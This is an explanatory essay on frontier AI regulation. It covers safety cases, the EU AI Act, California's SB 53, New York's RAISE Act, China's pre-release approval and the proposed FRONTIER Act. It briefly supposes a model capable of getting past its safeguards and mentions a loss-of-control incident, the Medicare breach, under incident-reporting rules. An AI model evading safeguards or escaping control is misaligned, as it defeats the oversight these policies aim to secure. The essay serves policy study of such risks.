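A safety case is one way to decide whether the safeguards in an if-then commitment are good enough. The developer begins with a claim, for example that a model will not cause a serious cyberattack if it is available only to 50 vetted companies. The developer then divides this claim into smaller ones about the model's skill, the vetting and the monitoring, and supports each with evidence. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

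A developer can pass every test on a list without explaining why those tests are enough, but with a safety case, the lack of that explanation counts against release.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four arguments that a developer could use:

- The model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- It might be capable, but the safeguards would stop it.
- It could get past the safeguards, but its behaviour shows that it would not try.
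- Other AI systems that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

The first argument, that a model isn't capable of causing serious harm, is the simplest, but developers are becoming less able to make it. OpenAI could cite GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network as some evidence. It can't do the same for Astra, so it has to rely on the model's safeguards and behaviour, which are harder to test.

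A safety case that depends on many claims can also be weaker than it looks. If it depends on five independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, there is only a 77% chance that all five are true.

People who prepare a safety case may also have decided that the system is safe before they start. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that 30 years of successful flying had proved the aircraft safe. An AI developer with a popular model could easily make the same mistake, so outsiders need to review the developer's reasoning.

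The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. It also requires a review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026.

### Duties to test, to publish and to get permission

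Rules that apply at the same stage can require very different things. Suppose a model might be able to break into hospital networks. If the law only requires a test, the developer has to check whether it can, but may keep the result private and release the model anyway. If the law requires the developer to publish its results, the hospitals will learn about the danger, perhaps on the day of release. Published results may still reveal little if the developer can choose what to test.

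A permission rule keeps the model off the market until an official outside the company approves it. It can offer the most protection or do the most damage, depending on how well and how quickly the official decides. A two-month approval process would have taken up most of the time between the releases of Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessor.

### What the rules require at each stage

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their AI models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promises are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, though it should consult its government and other trusted parties.

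**The European Union** has gone further. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies that sign the July 2025 code of practice agree to run lighter tests at set points during development and complete a full risk assessment before release. They normally send the EU's AI Office a report by release, and they promise to go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

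The provider doesn't need the AI Office's approval, but the European Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments agreed in 2026 keep the timetable for general-purpose models but postpone the Act's duties for most high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, until December 2027. Until then, the Act won't require providers to assess such software before they sell it.

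California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly requires developers to publish information. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the law's main requirements as safety frameworks, reports on new models, reports of critical incidents and whistleblower protections. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the catastrophic risks it addresses include 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

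The law does not prescribe a particular test, but a large developer has to follow the framework it has published. California has therefore made the action in an if-then commitment enforceable while letting the company choose the condition that triggers it. The company can change that condition later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a stronger objection in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and so must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

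New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, as the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) reports. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois has followed the same approach with SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks in these laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

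| Rule | During training | Internal use | Release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Assess risks "as appropriate" | No separate duty | Assess risks first | Continue to assess risks |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Lighter tests at set points | The code covers it; the Act is unclear | Full assessment, with a report to the AI Office | Report serious incidents; update the assessment |
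| California's SB 53 | Follow the published framework | Send the state regular summaries of the risk | Publish a report by the day of release | Report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Follow the published framework | Describe how the company manages the risk | Publish a report by the day of release | Report incidents within 72 hours |
| Anthropic's policy | No promise to pause if safeguards are late | Covered by risk reports every three to six months | Publish test results | Further risk reports |
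| Google DeepMind's framework | Regular tests against alert thresholds | Safety case for some models that could accelerate AI research | Safety case if a model reaches a critical level | Update the safety case |

None of these rules requires a developer to get an official's permission before releasing a model, and they begin to apply at different stages of development. Only the EU's code sets out a fairly detailed legal route to testing during training, and a company can decline to sign it, as Meta did.

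### China's approval before release

China requires approval, but mostly for other risks. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion.

A Chinese technical standard from 2024 explains how to test such a service. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Few Western laws try to set numerical limits on both missed refusals and unnecessary ones.

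Many of the questions concern political content, discrimination and privacy. A model could get a perfect score and still be able to break into a power company's computers. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so they apply too late to prevent an accident in the laboratory.

Chinese guidance has a wider scope than these rules. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework among the developments of September 2026. The previous version already warned about loss of control and help with weapons, but it imposed no binding duties.

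### SB 53 after a year

A year after California passed SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) examined how the state should apply it. The paper presents the law as a response to the evidence dilemma. Because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions, and public bodies then check what the companies report. If the law works, legislators will know more when they write the next one.

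Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs better independent evaluators, more information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates its own research. Officials also have to decide how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports to examine first. The law had been in force for only ten months, too short a time to tell whether it had made any model safer. One of the study's authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, though its recommendations would mean more scrutiny for both companies.

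The gap in incident reporting comes partly from how SB 53 defines incidents. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it probably did not qualify on that ground. The definition also excludes many other near misses.

California has begun to address the shortage of evaluators. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). He also signed Adam's Law, which requires companion chatbot companies to undergo outside child-safety audits. Legislators passed that law after the deaths and lawsuits of the previous two years, so they required assessment in response to harm.

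### The FRONTIER Act

The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft bill that the advocacy group Future of Life Institute published on 4 December 2026, notes that "no federal law requires risk evaluation before release." Several people tried to change this during the year. Amodei argued for compulsory testing in an essay in June, and in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body, which could update the tests as models improve without Congress having to pass a new law each time.

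The most detailed bill is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. Its duties increase with a company's size:

- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on it, including the results of its risk assessments, by the day of release.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also follow a published framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an independent auditor every year. It would report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months.
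- If revenue exceeds $5 billion and AI spending reaches $10 billion, the developer would have to let a licensed outside organisation assess its safety continuously, with a report at least every six months.

The bill would bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model without registering. The registration form covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and no official judges whether the model is safe. The bill also does not provide for government testing before release.

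The Commerce Secretary could still restrict a model's development, internal use or release after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, so the burden of proof would fall on the government and a company could proceed by default.

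Outside assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard meets Sunstein's demand to consider the risks on both sides, but assessors can't apply it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such estimates too unreliable to guide policy, and two honest assessors could easily disagree.

The bill is stronger than SB 53 on incidents. It requires developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not someone is hurt, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The Medicare breach would probably have qualified. But the report would have gone confidentially to the Commerce Department, and the bill would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

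Most of these duties would start a year or more after the bill became law. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### Who could stop a release?

Other proposals give the government or independent testers more power over a release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require government testing of the most powerful models before they reached the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) adds that the Energy Department would run the tests, some of them classified. This is an advantage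 for dangers such as nuclear weapons, because the government knows things about them that no AI company should.

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell published principles that included federal testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

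The companies' own proposals are milder. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses an OpenAI plan that would make a test before release compulsory but would not let it block the release. Anthropic reportedly gave legislators a draft bill that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). Critics accused it of letting technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* gives the threshold as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The threshold refers to potential harm, so the government could use this power before 50 people had died, but not against a model that seemed likely to kill ten.

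| Proposal | Compulsory test before release? | Who could stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes, by the Energy Department | The government, by keeping an untested model off the market |
| OpenAI's plan | Yes | Nobody, on the basis of the test |
| FRONTIER Act | No | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Anthropic's reported draft | Not known | The Commerce Department, if a catastrophe is imminent |
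| AI Threat Prevention Act | Yes, by independent testers, and before internal use | The most dangerous systems would be illegal |

The Future of Life Institute's draft is the only one in the table that clearly combines early testing with an outright ban. It requires a test before internal use, which addresses dangers that a check at release would miss. The ban is harder to assess. If it depended on capability alone, it would have kept Mythos Preview away from the partners that used it to defend software.

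### The opposition

President Trump prefers voluntary measures. Lau and colleagues recount that in September 2026 he dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" and promised not to hinder the industry's growth. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord committing the companies to internal controls, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that in November he acknowledged AI's "bad elements" but told foreign leaders that the United States opposed any robust regulation.

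The accord has much in common with the FRONTIER Act's audits, but a company that abandoned it would face no fine. The revised promises of the previous two years are a good reason to doubt that the accord is enough. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trump has also set up a task force, which is due to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

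Some opponents think that established companies want regulation to keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. A fixed cost does take a larger share of a small company's budget. A $10 million assessment would take 1% of a $1 billion budget but only 0.1% of a $10 billion one. The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this problem by imposing its most expensive duties only on the largest developers. The objection is stronger against requiring a licence for every new model, since a start-up may run out of money while it waits months for approval.

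Large companies may also want a federal law because it would replace stricter state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risk, and Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years. A single standard would spare companies from following 50 sets of rules, but if it proved too weak, states could not adopt a stronger one.

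Ball's (2025) draft law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, offers an alternative to precautionary rules. It would require transparency, rely on the courts to deal with harm, and set a national learning period of three years. This is close to Casper and colleagues' process regulation, but with a temporary hold on anything stricter. Three years is a long time to wait, because a skill that doubles every four months would double nine times, to about 500 times its original level. The lawsuits over harm to minors also suggest that courts would not keep up.

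Federal and state officials can also use existing laws after an incident. In October the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about recent security incidents. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. If the court agrees, it will use existing law to set a condition on future development in a lawsuit about past harm.

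Congress has been slower. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill that month (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

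Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every Democrat supported a bill requiring testing and Trump vetoed it, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.
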